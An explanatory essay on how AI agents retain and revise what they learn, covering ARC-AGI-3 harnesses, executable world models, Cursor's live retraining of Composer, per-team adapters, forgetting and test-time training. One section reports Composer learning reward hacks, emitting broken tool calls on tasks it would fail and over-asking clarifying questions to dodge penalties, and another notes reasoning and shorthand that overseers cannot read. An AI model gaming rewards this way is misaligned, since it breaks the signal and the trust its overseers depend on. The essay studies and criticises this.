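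The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the baseline, in which 458 people played without instructions. The baseline is stricter than average human performance, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Experiments count as actions, so an agent can't score well by trying everything.

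ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and holds others back for testing. The public games are easier and may have been in the training data of models trained after March, so a score on the public set means less than the same score on the held-back "semi-private" set.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces to explain these low scores. Rodionov (2026) summarises the failures in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. Some agents noticed the local effect of an action but never worked out the correct general rule. Others mistook the game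 for a familiar one and applied the wrong concepts, or got through an early level without learning anything that helped on the next. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best score to 7.78%.

### Two settings that tripled a score

That score puzzled OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI staff read its attempts, they found two faults in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it replies. It kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. For example, the history might show that Sol had moved left 40 turns earlier, but not that it did so to test whether a wall was solid. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the early moves were lost too.

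OpenAI replaced both features with the settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private text in the conversation from one action to the next. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, and the model continues from the summary. On the public set, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at each turn.

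OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings and recommends it at the end of its post. But ARC Prize found an even larger gap when it ran OpenAI's next model itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize tested the model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

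| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Astra did much worse when it thought less per turn if it had only its notes, but the amount of thinking hardly mattered with the adapter. OpenAI's explanation for Sol probably applies here too. A model that has lost its earlier thinking must redo it every turn, and it recovers less when it thinks less. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% score compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% score.

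TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. On that setting, a model should produce little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. If so, most of the benefit came from keeping the history of play available and summarising it well, rather than from saved reasoning. But the two harnesses differ in both respects, so these runs can't separate the effects.

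Much press coverage in September, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months for models restricted to their own notes.

ARC Prize released its results for the year on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

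The adapter scores are a more realistic measure of what a deployed system can learn, because companies do deploy models with these settings. The Standard scores measure only how much of what a model has worked out gets into its notes. In December, Astra lost 30 points when it had to depend on its notes. A company that treats an agent's notes as a full account of what the agent has learned should expect a similar kind of gap.

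### One revision, step by step

An agent can also write its world model as a program. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness built around this idea, and LS20, one of the public games, shows how it works. The player in LS20 carries a symbol, the "key", and must change it to match a target, then reach the goal before running out of energy.

The agent first decides what the coloured cells are. It writes code that turns the raw grid into objects with properties, such as a key with a position, a colour and a rotation. Then it writes rules for how each action changes those properties. Together these make up a program *P*, which the harness calls in a fixed way:

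(*ô*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ₊₁) = *P*(*z*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *o*ₜ is the grid the agent sees at step *t*, *a*ₜ is its action, and *z*ₜ is the information the program carries over from earlier steps, since one grid may not show everything that matters. The program returns *ô*ₜ₊₁, its prediction of the next grid, and an updated *z*.

Next, the harness tests the program *P* by replaying every recorded observation and action through it and listing the steps where the prediction differs from the real result. The program passes only if the list is empty. Otherwise, the agent sees what the program predicted and what really happened, rewrites the code and runs the whole history again.

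A program that passes can serve as a simulator. The agent names a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a spot where it can test something it is unsure of. A standard search algorithm then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the target inside the program, without using any moves in the real game. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time, comparing each result with the prediction. On level 3 of LS20, the program had no rule for the game's colour rotator, so it predicted that the key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The harness stopped at this first mismatch, discarded the rest of the plan and reported the result to the agent, which could then revise the program to account for it.

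The same method would suit the purchasing agent. Suppose its program stores one average delay for each supplier and assumes that express freight halves it. The valve and cable suppliers are both six days late on average, so the program predicts three days for each with express freight. In the records, express orders were 5.5 days late for valves and 3.5 for cables. The agent could repair the program by splitting each delay into customs and transport, with express freight halving only the transport part, or by adding an exception for each supplier. Either version would match the past records. But for a new supplier that loses three days in customs and three in transport, the split version predicts 4.5 days with express freight, while the version with exceptions applies the old rule and predicts three.

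So a clean replay shows only that a program fits the past. Rodionov makes the same point about games, where a program's match with past observations doesn't show whether it is right about situations the agent hasn't tried. He therefore prompts the agent at intervals to replace special cases with shared rules, on the principle that simpler explanations tend to carry over better to new cases. In all but the weakest of the four combinations of model and effort he tried, agents that received these prompts scored higher than agents that only had to keep a program.

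*OPINE-World* (Courtis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the categories more directly. The system tracks ontology error, a measure of how inadequate its current object types are, and explores first where that error is high. For instance, if two blocks that the program classes as walls behave differently when pushed, the program may need two types of object rather than a new rule for walls. OPINE-World solved 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4%. Among the ARC-AGI-3 systems described here, it comes closest to treating a change of ontology as a separate event from a change of rule.

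### What the program contributes

All of Schema's ARC-AGI-3 scores are on the 25 public games. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, where it could also keep notes and run code. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort rose from 62.3% in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, to 96.7% with Schema, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4% to 86.1%. These September figures are cleaner than the ones announced in July (98.98% and 95.35%), for which the team ran one model configuration first, reran the games that scored below 80 with a stronger one and kept the better result.

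To find out which parts of the harness mattered, they removed one part at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took the most actions in the human baseline.

| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Prose description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No test against the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No comparison with predictions while acting | 52.4% |

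The largest loss came from removing the check during play. On level 2 of LS20, the agent without it assumed that refuelling stations could be used repeatedly, when they work only once. The agent carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had already failed within the same plan. It scored six points below the version with no program. Ten games are too few to make much of that difference, but a program that isn't checked against events may well be worse than a paragraph of prose, because the agent can confidently take many actions based on the program's errors.

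Testing against the whole history guards against a different error, in which a revision fixes the latest problem but breaks rules that had worked before. In a game about mirrors, the agent without this test made this error when it revised its program to identify the piece it was moving. The program's predictions improved on the current level, but its agreement with the full record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

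Rodionov is more sceptical about programs. He compared four versions of a Codex agent, each with the same access to files and Python. The first had to maintain a written description of the game, and the second had to maintain an executable model as well. The third added the simplification prompts, and the fourth added exact replay tests with ready-made tools. He ran each version on the 25 public games with two language models at two levels of effort. A better language model or more effort often raised the score by more than changing the version did. With the stronger language model, GPT-5.5, the version with only a written description beat the one with a plain executable model at both levels of effort. The version with replay tests always came first, sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources.

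Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol. With replay tests, it completed every public level and reached about 99% efficiency. At maximum effort, it also completed every level with only the written description, taking 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This is hard to reconcile with the 62.3% that Zeng and colleagues measured for the same model and effort in plain Codex, where it cleared 15 of the 25 games. Rodionov's agent had a standing instruction to maintain a description of how the game works, and a controller that prompted it to continue and restarted failed levels. Either the instruction or the controller could explain much of the difference, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly. His result still makes it doubtful that writing the theory as a program is essential. Keeping an explicit theory and returning to it may matter more, and the program may help mainly by making the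 theory easy to test.

Strong models also write programs without being told to. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), describes a trial in which the developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of events. His prompt didn't mention simulators or world models. Over the 25 public games, Opus 5 wrote 269 programs with nearly 12,700 lines of code. It wrote code to read the grid for every game and search functions for 23 of them, but a working simulator for only nine. It still finished 24 games at the first attempt and scored 96.2%, compared with 30.2% on the official test, which used a more basic harness and probably harder games. Opus 5 therefore finished most games without a full simulator. *Tycho* (2026), another system for these games, makes the executable model optional.

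A complete log may account for much of an agent's performance by itself. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the 25 games with a log kept outside the context, from which the agent retrieves only the parts it needs. The research behind that design found that it achieved similar scores to Schema and a similar system with between a sixth and a fourth of their billed tokens. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in the December prizes with much the same idea, a full history that the model searches with code. By contrast, ARC Prize describes The Duck, a prize-winning harness, as continually dropping its oldest messages. The Duck runs a fairly small open model, and its makers at Tufa Labs found that adding hand-built tools made it perform worse.

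### Keeping a revision after the task ends

The games provide little evidence about memory from one job to the next, because Rodionov's agents carried nothing from one game to another and Berman's threw away their tools after each game. What an agent learned about colour rotators lasted only through the later levels of that game. For the purchasing agent, this would be like learning one supplier's habits during one long order.

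Two other benchmarks in Zeng and colleagues cover somewhat longer periods. MazeBench involves tens of thousands of interactions in a single environment. Schema with GPT-6 Astra reached the median of the top 50 human players on it. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules, in which a wrong guess can lose the player a life. At medium effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games in Schema, losing 34 lives, and 11 in the basic harness, losing 96. The costs are more informative about memory. On levels cleared in both harnesses, Schema was more expensive at first but cheaper from the ninth level to the fourteenth. One would expect this if an agent builds a program early and then reuses it, though harder levels might also favour Schema for other reasons.

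Claude Code and Codex already let an agent carry a revision into later sessions by keeping notes in files. Retained reasoning and compaction, which ChatGPT and Codex use, instead preserve what the model needs within one continuing conversation. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes an agent that keeps memory entries, "skills" it can run again, and subagents, which are helper agents for particular jobs. Before each decision, the harness gives the model an overview of what is stored. An agent with a skill called "estimate customs time" could apply last year's distinction to this year's suppliers without rereading last year's messages.

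Lasting records can also become inaccurate. Prose degrades as an agent repeatedly summarises and rewrites it, which is one reason Zeng and colleagues gave for using programs. A note can also be false from the start. If a supplier falsely tells the purchasing agent by email that all its delays happen in customs, and the agent writes this down, every later session will begin from that claim. If the agent instead wrote the rule as a program and tested it against tracking records, the rule would fail as soon as the records showed goods sitting in a warehouse. But if the supplier also writes the tracking messages and falsifies them, the rule will pass.

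### Which records a person can read

Anyone with access to an agent's notes, logs and programs can read them and correct or delete a line, but may not understand what they mean. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and that it developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning moves. If an agent kept such shorthand in a notes file, a reader would have to work out what each symbol stood for. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't reward agents for writing notes that people can follow.

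A log has the opposite weakness. It is complete and plain, but it contains only what happened, not what the agent concluded from it.

Developers can't read or edit the private reasoning that a model retains between responses. OpenAI explains that with its interface, the developer's software passes back an identifier for the previous response, and the reasoning carries over automatically. The developer can discard everything by ending the conversation, but can't remove one mistaken belief from the reasoning. A summary made by compaction is also hard to check, even for someone who can read it, because finding what it left out requires comparing it with the original history.

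Programs are the easiest of these records to test. A manager could run the purchasing agent's program on two invented orders that differ only in where the days were lost, and see whether it distinguishes customs delays from transport delays. This applies the test for an operative concept to a file. It shows what the program distinguishes, but the agent may not be using the program. When Zeng and colleagues removed the search function, the agent entered level 5 of LS20 with a program that passed all 252 of its checks, then worked out its routes by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. Even in the complete system, the agent may commit to a sequence of actions it devised without a search. The manager would therefore also need the harness's record of which plans came from the program.

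When the plans do come from the program, the high scores suggest that a readable world model need not lower performance much. Schema scored 99.2%, close to the 99.9% that Astra reached with its reasoning hidden, but Schema played the easier public games and the model inside it still reasoned privately.

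## Retraining a product's model on live use

A company can keep training its model on what users do, so that one customer's session helps change the weights used for everyone, whereas notes and programs leave the model that reads them unchanged. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes any such method by when the learning happens, where the new ability is stored, and what drives the update. At Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, the learning happens every few hours, the new ability is stored in the weights, and users' reactions drive the update.

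### Five hours from one Composer to the next

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its own coding model, by reinforcement learning (RL) on real use. Coding models usually train on simulated projects, where a program simulates the user's computer. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate that person.

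Each cycle starts with the checkpoint currently serving users. Cursor records how people respond to it, over billions of tokens, and converts those responses into rewards. The training system then adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for any serious loss of ability, using its own CursorBench among other tests. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which limits how long the tests can run.

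Cursor retrains quickly to keep the training data "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the model being trained or almost the same model. With week-old data, Cursor would be correcting the mistakes of a model it had already replaced. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch of sessions before any progress shows.

Composer's weights stay fixed during a single request, like those of any other language model. But Cursor has shortened the cycle of training, release and replacement from months to hours.

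Cursor compared versions by A/B testing, in which different users get different models. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The measures also closely resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on. They are good evidence that users liked the new checkpoints a little better, but only weakly suggest that the model understood programming any better.

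### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure.

Composer has to issue a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Although the discarded examples never reached the training system, Composer probably learned this because its valid attempts at hard tasks did, and their low scores made such attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions have to add up to one, so something else became more likely, and broken calls were the one option that training never made less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as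 failures.

To do this selectively, Composer needed some internal estimate of whether it was about to fail. Training probably only had to connect an existing estimate to a new action. The trick also worked because broken calls went unpenalized, which was a fact about Cursor's data processing, not code. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but the same behaviour could appear in a model with no representation of how Cursor handles its data.

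In the other hack, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from its edits, so a bad edit lowered the score but a question never did. Asking is often right when an instruction is vague, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop, and the rate of edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not intervened. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. This again suggests that the model could sort edits by risk, though the edit rate would also have fallen if Composer had become more hesitant about everything.

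Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live training, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each hack amounts to a bug report. This is partly right, but complaints correct the model only if the reward reflects them. The reward didn't do so for the clarifying questions, and more training would have made the behaviour worse until a person stepped in.

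### A model for each team

All of Composer's users share one set of weights, though Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Engram, a startup founded in 2025, has built its whole business on training separate models. Quartz (2026) reported that it launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding and with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as early partners. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin said the company trains a model for each team on the team's documents and its conversations with agents, so that the model knows the organisation as a long-serving employee would.

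Retraining a full model for every team would be far too expensive, so Engram mostly trains adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA leaves it alone and learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.8% as many. The context's effect on a single token was equivalent to a rank-one change that wasn't saved. The LoRA adapter in this example can make a change of rank up to 16, and it is saved in a file. One frozen model can serve a thousand teams, each with its own file, and deleting a team's file removes everything its adapter learned, including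 anything useful.

Engram promised each customer a "continuously improving memory" in its launch announcement, which appeared on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports a more modest experiment. The company gave open-weight models a fixed set of notes about a workspace and trained LoRA adapters by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalising cost. The three workspaces were an invented law firm with about 100 million tokens of documents, the data warehouse of an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own Notion pages. Accuracy on questions kept out of training rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes.

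Engram then let the notes change. After 23 million tokens of edits, a model trained once on the original notes still did better than an untrained one. If the adapter had mainly stored the contents of the notes, its advantage should have faded as the notes changed. Engram concludes that the model had learned general strategies, such as which notes to open and when to check the original document, while the facts stayed outside its weights.

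This was a single round of training on prepared tasks, so it doesn't show a model learning from live use week after week. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram's Microsoft 365 work as a pilot and its agents for Notion as still in development. Co-founder Dan Biderman told Sequoia Capital that the hard part is deciding what to put into the weights and what to leave outside, and that facts which keep changing are difficult to imprint at all.

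### The general assistants stay frozen

There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta was updating the weights of a general assistant from live use by December 2026. What these companies call memory is mostly text. Meta's Active Memory, introduced in *Muse Wonder* (2026), carries context about the user from one conversation to the next and retrieves the relevant details. According to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that in such designs everything that persists is outside the weights.

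A company that uses this year's conversations to train next year's model is following the ordinary replacement cycle. But AI companies seldom disclose how often they change the weights behind a product, so one could be running a loop like Cursor's without saying so. Biderman has the impression that the frontier laboratories treat memory and continual learning as product work for now, and put most of their money and talent into one very capable general model.

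Baseten (2026), an AI company, argued in February that continual weight updates are intractable for generalist models, which pushes deployment towards narrow experts. Cursor's success with its Composer model fits that view, since Composer does only one kind of work, programming. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* places more emphasis on trust. A business that routinely lets a model alter itself needs answers about privacy, poisoned data and how to undo a bad update. Gradient Flow expects weight updates to catch on first where usage is heavy and feedback is clear, and both are true of programming.

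### How new training damages old learning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, so if none of those examples involve French grammar, the step can damage the network's grasp of it.

Baseten researchers O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by writing twenty invented facts, one after another, into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next. They trained some models on the same sentence in two formats for each fact, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings,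 questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

The researchers graded answers both leniently and strictly. A model asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen might answer only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. A lenient grader accepts that fact as an answer, but a strict one requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. With repeated sentences, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact they couldn't apply. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points.

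After training on all twenty facts, models taught with repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen, compared with 46% for models taught with varied examples. In a further experiment, whether a model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught the *later* ones. Strict accuracy on a fact was 8 or 9% when ten repetitively taught facts followed it and 44 to 48% when the ten were taught with varied examples, regardless of how the researchers had taught the original.

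Forgetting was also less complete than the model's wrong answers suggested. In 54 cases from the repeated-sentence runs, the model failed every question about a fact, yet the fact's sentence typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Information about Zorvathine was still in the weights but no longer affected the answers, much like an inert representation. A few wrong answers therefore don't prove to an operator that a model has forgotten a customer's secret.

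There are several remedies, and each has a price. Replay mixes some old examples into every new batch, so the old abilities stay under test, but the company has to keep the old data and may not be allowed to. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In one well-known version, training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *L*ₙₑw(*θ*) + *λ* Σ *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²

where *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*ᵢ\* is its value before the new training, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect them. A high *λ* preserves the past and also makes the model slow to correct it. Separate adapters leave the original weights alone, but something has to choose the right adapter for each request, and adapters that are active together can interfere. O'Neill and colleagues tried forcing successive adapters to work in more separate directions. The overlap between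 them fell by more than half, and accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts went from 44.4% to 46.7%, too small a change to establish any benefit.

Long training can cause a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning anything new. Some units can get stuck. For instance, a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no signal that would change it. Protecting old weights doesn't solve this, because a network can keep all its old abilities and still lose plasticity. Richard Sutton and his colleagues proposed continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to new random values during training.

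### The case for never stopping

Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, another podcast interview, they base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore an approximation, which it has to keep updating as it meets new parts of the world. On this view, it is a mistake in principle to train an agent and then freeze it, and synthetic data can't replace experience of the world because it comes from something simpler. Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant, since people and animals never learn in any other way.

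Cursor makes a smaller version of the same argument for training on real sessions, because its simulated projects left out the user. The hypothesis supports constant updating but doesn't settle where the updates should go, since a frozen model with a growing file of notes also revises its approximation. To show that the model itself should change, Sutton and Javed also need to claim that some of what an agent learns can't be written down usefully. Lin argues along these lines that a model has to internalise basic facts before it can combine them into more complex ideas, and the recite-but-not-use results show that internalising them takes more than exposure.

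Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test that algorithm, so their results don't refute him, but they show that the common methods are some way from a cure, even for twenty sentences. Continual backprop resets idle units, which addresses plasticity more directly than forgetting. A demonstration in a large language model would be much more persuasive than his assurance.

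### Different changes favour different methods

A company that can handle a change through notes, prompts or weights has to choose among them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, under several kinds of change. GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone and rewrite the model's instructions, which ACE keeps as a list of tips called a playbook. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on correct answers, and SDFT does the same while pulling the model towards its previous version. GRPO and SDPO train the model using scores given to its own attempts. Cartridges compresses documents into a trained memory that the frozen model reads, and In-place TTT makes small weight changes that are discarded after each input.

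| What changes | Test | Best result | Notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, alone in finishing at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% in finance and lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between monthly snapshots | GRPO, with the best balance of new facts and old | GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged unchanged ones |
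| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE did worse on future years |
| Surroundings the agent alters | Chains of dependent tasks in Gmail | ACE and SFT both beat no learning (only these two were tried) | Success fell close to zero by ten steps |

A method that retains old information can combine faint signals over years, but that retention also makes it slow to replace a fact that has become false. Reinforcement learning adapts readily when the score is reliable but fits noise when it isn't. In the Gmail tests, the playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains, while fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs took the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40%. The models were different and received different help, so the figures don't show which method is better.

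Some of the best methods won by small margins. Many of the Wikipedia "changes" were formatting edits, and in a cleaned-up version most of the damage to unchanged facts disappeared, along with most of the learning. The best methods, GRPO and SDPO, reached a word-overlap score of about 0.22 on the last batch of changed facts, compared with 0.17 before any training. In finance, SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but by the end of the sequence only one future year was left, with 50 test filings. The standard error on 50 filings is about 7 points, so random guessing could plausibly score that high.

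The comparison also left out the obvious alternative of search. None of the eight methods lets the model look up a fact when it needs it, though a search would find a fact that changed on Wikipedia last month. The study concludes that rewriting prompts is insufficient under most kinds of change, and its results support that conclusion for an 8-billion-weight model that doesn't reason before answering. They don't show that such a model needs new weights in cases where a stronger one could use a searchable file.

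### Habits, and perhaps some concepts

Loops like Cursor's probably change habits and preferences much more than concepts. Little information reaches the weights. A user who deletes an edit shows that something was wrong with it, but not what. The wanted and unwanted behaviours Cursor reported concern when to edit, when to ask and how to call a tool, and a model could learn all of them by linking new actions to distinctions it could already make. Engram's adapters are the clearest case, because they kept their advantage even after the facts they had trained on were rewritten.

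A new habit can still make a model start using a concept it already had. Before the broken tool calls, Composer may have had an estimate of its own chance of failure that didn't affect how it formatted a call. Afterwards, the estimate seems to have affected the formatting. The behaviour could change in a way that mattered without a new category, though nobody has reported looking inside the model to check.

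Nothing in the method rules out new concepts either. Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor retrains it on whether buyers accept its proposals for express freight. With only the valve and cable suppliers, the agent could predict their decisions by making an exception for valves. With ten thousand suppliers on different routes, and tracking records in the context, it would be simpler to separate customs time from transport time. The taxi model learned more of Manhattan from random routes than from efficient ones, and varied examples made facts usable where repetition didn't. Retraining on sufficiently varied live use could have a similar effect.

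Jackson and colleagues report no test that would detect it. Acceptance rates can't detect it, because learning a list of exceptions would raise them too. The vendor would have to compare the old and new checkpoints on orders from suppliers absent from both checkpoints' training data.

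## Models that change their own weights while working

Cursor replaces Composer's weights every few hours, but they stay fixed during any one request. In test-time training, gradient steps change some of a model's weights while it processes a task. Ordinary training sets the model's slow weights, which stay fixed in use, while its fast weights keep changing as it reads. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in these terms, though the idea of fast weights dates from the 1980s.

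In a frozen model, the context has the effect of a weight change, but the weights stay the same. A model with fast weights overwrites some of its weights, and the new values apply to everything it reads afterwards.

### A memory made of weights

Attention keeps an entry for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, which makes long texts expensive. A test-time training layer keeps a small network of fixed size instead. For each token, the slow weights compute a key, which works as a label, and a value, which is the content to file under that label. The small network *f*, with fast weights *W*, should output the value when it receives the key. Its loss measures how far off it is:

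ℓ(*W*; *k*, *v*) = ½ ‖*f*(*k*; *W*) − *v*‖²

After each token, the layer changes the fast weights by one gradient step:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η* ∇ℓ(*W*ₜ₋₁; *k*ₜ, *v*ₜ)

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, and *η* sets the size of the step. To look something up, the layer computes a query (a key to search with) and runs the small network on it.

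The smallest possible memory has a single weight *w* and outputs *w* times the key. If the key is always 1 and the value to store is *v*, the loss is ½(*w* − *v*)² and the gradient is *w* − *v*. With a step size of 0.5, each step closes half the gap between *w* and *v*. Starting from 0, two steps towards the value 2 move *w* to 1 and then to 1.5. If a value of −1 then arrives with the same key, one step moves *w* to 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.25. The error on the old value has grown from 0.5 to 1.75, and the error on the new value is still 1.25.

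This is a minimal example of catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because both values share a key. If the memory instead had two weights and the values had separate keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the update for −1 would change only the second weight, from 0 to −0.5. The first would stay at 1.5, so the memory would recall the old value as accurately as before.

The keys therefore matter as much as the update rule. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a year of orders into such a memory. If the slow weights give the valve and cable orders the same key because both are "six days late", the memory will blend what it learns about them. If the keys already reflect where the delays occurred, it can hold a separate value for each. This kind of memory is good at storing new facts using distinctions the slow weights can already make, but much less suited to adding a distinction.

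Each test-time training layer in a full model has its own fast weights and loss. When *f* is a single table of weights, the layer becomes DeltaNet, an earlier design, as Tandon, Dalal and colleagues note in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). A deeper *f* can store relations that a single table can't.

### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting to a memory of this kind. If *M* stands for the fast weights and *S* for the latest change to them, the update is

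*S*ₜ = *β*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *η*ₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The three Google researchers call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory's prediction is far off. The gradient soon shrinks after a striking event, so a memory driven by the gradient alone could miss important details that come just afterwards. Momentum, set by *β*, carries part of the last change into the next one so that the memory stores those details too. The forgetting rate *α* shrinks old content to make room for new content.

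In the one-weight example, *w* is 1.5 when the new value, −1, arrives, and its last change was +0.5. If half of that change carries over, the next change is 0.25 − 1.25 = −1, and *w* becomes 0.5. Without momentum it would have been 0.25, which is closer to the new value. With no momentum and complete forgetting, *w* becomes −1.25, which is close to the new value but leaves an error of 3.25 on the old one. Momentum helps while the subject stays the same but hurts when it changes. Titans therefore computes *α*, *β* and *η* from each input, using slow weights that learned during training when to keep old information and when to discard it.

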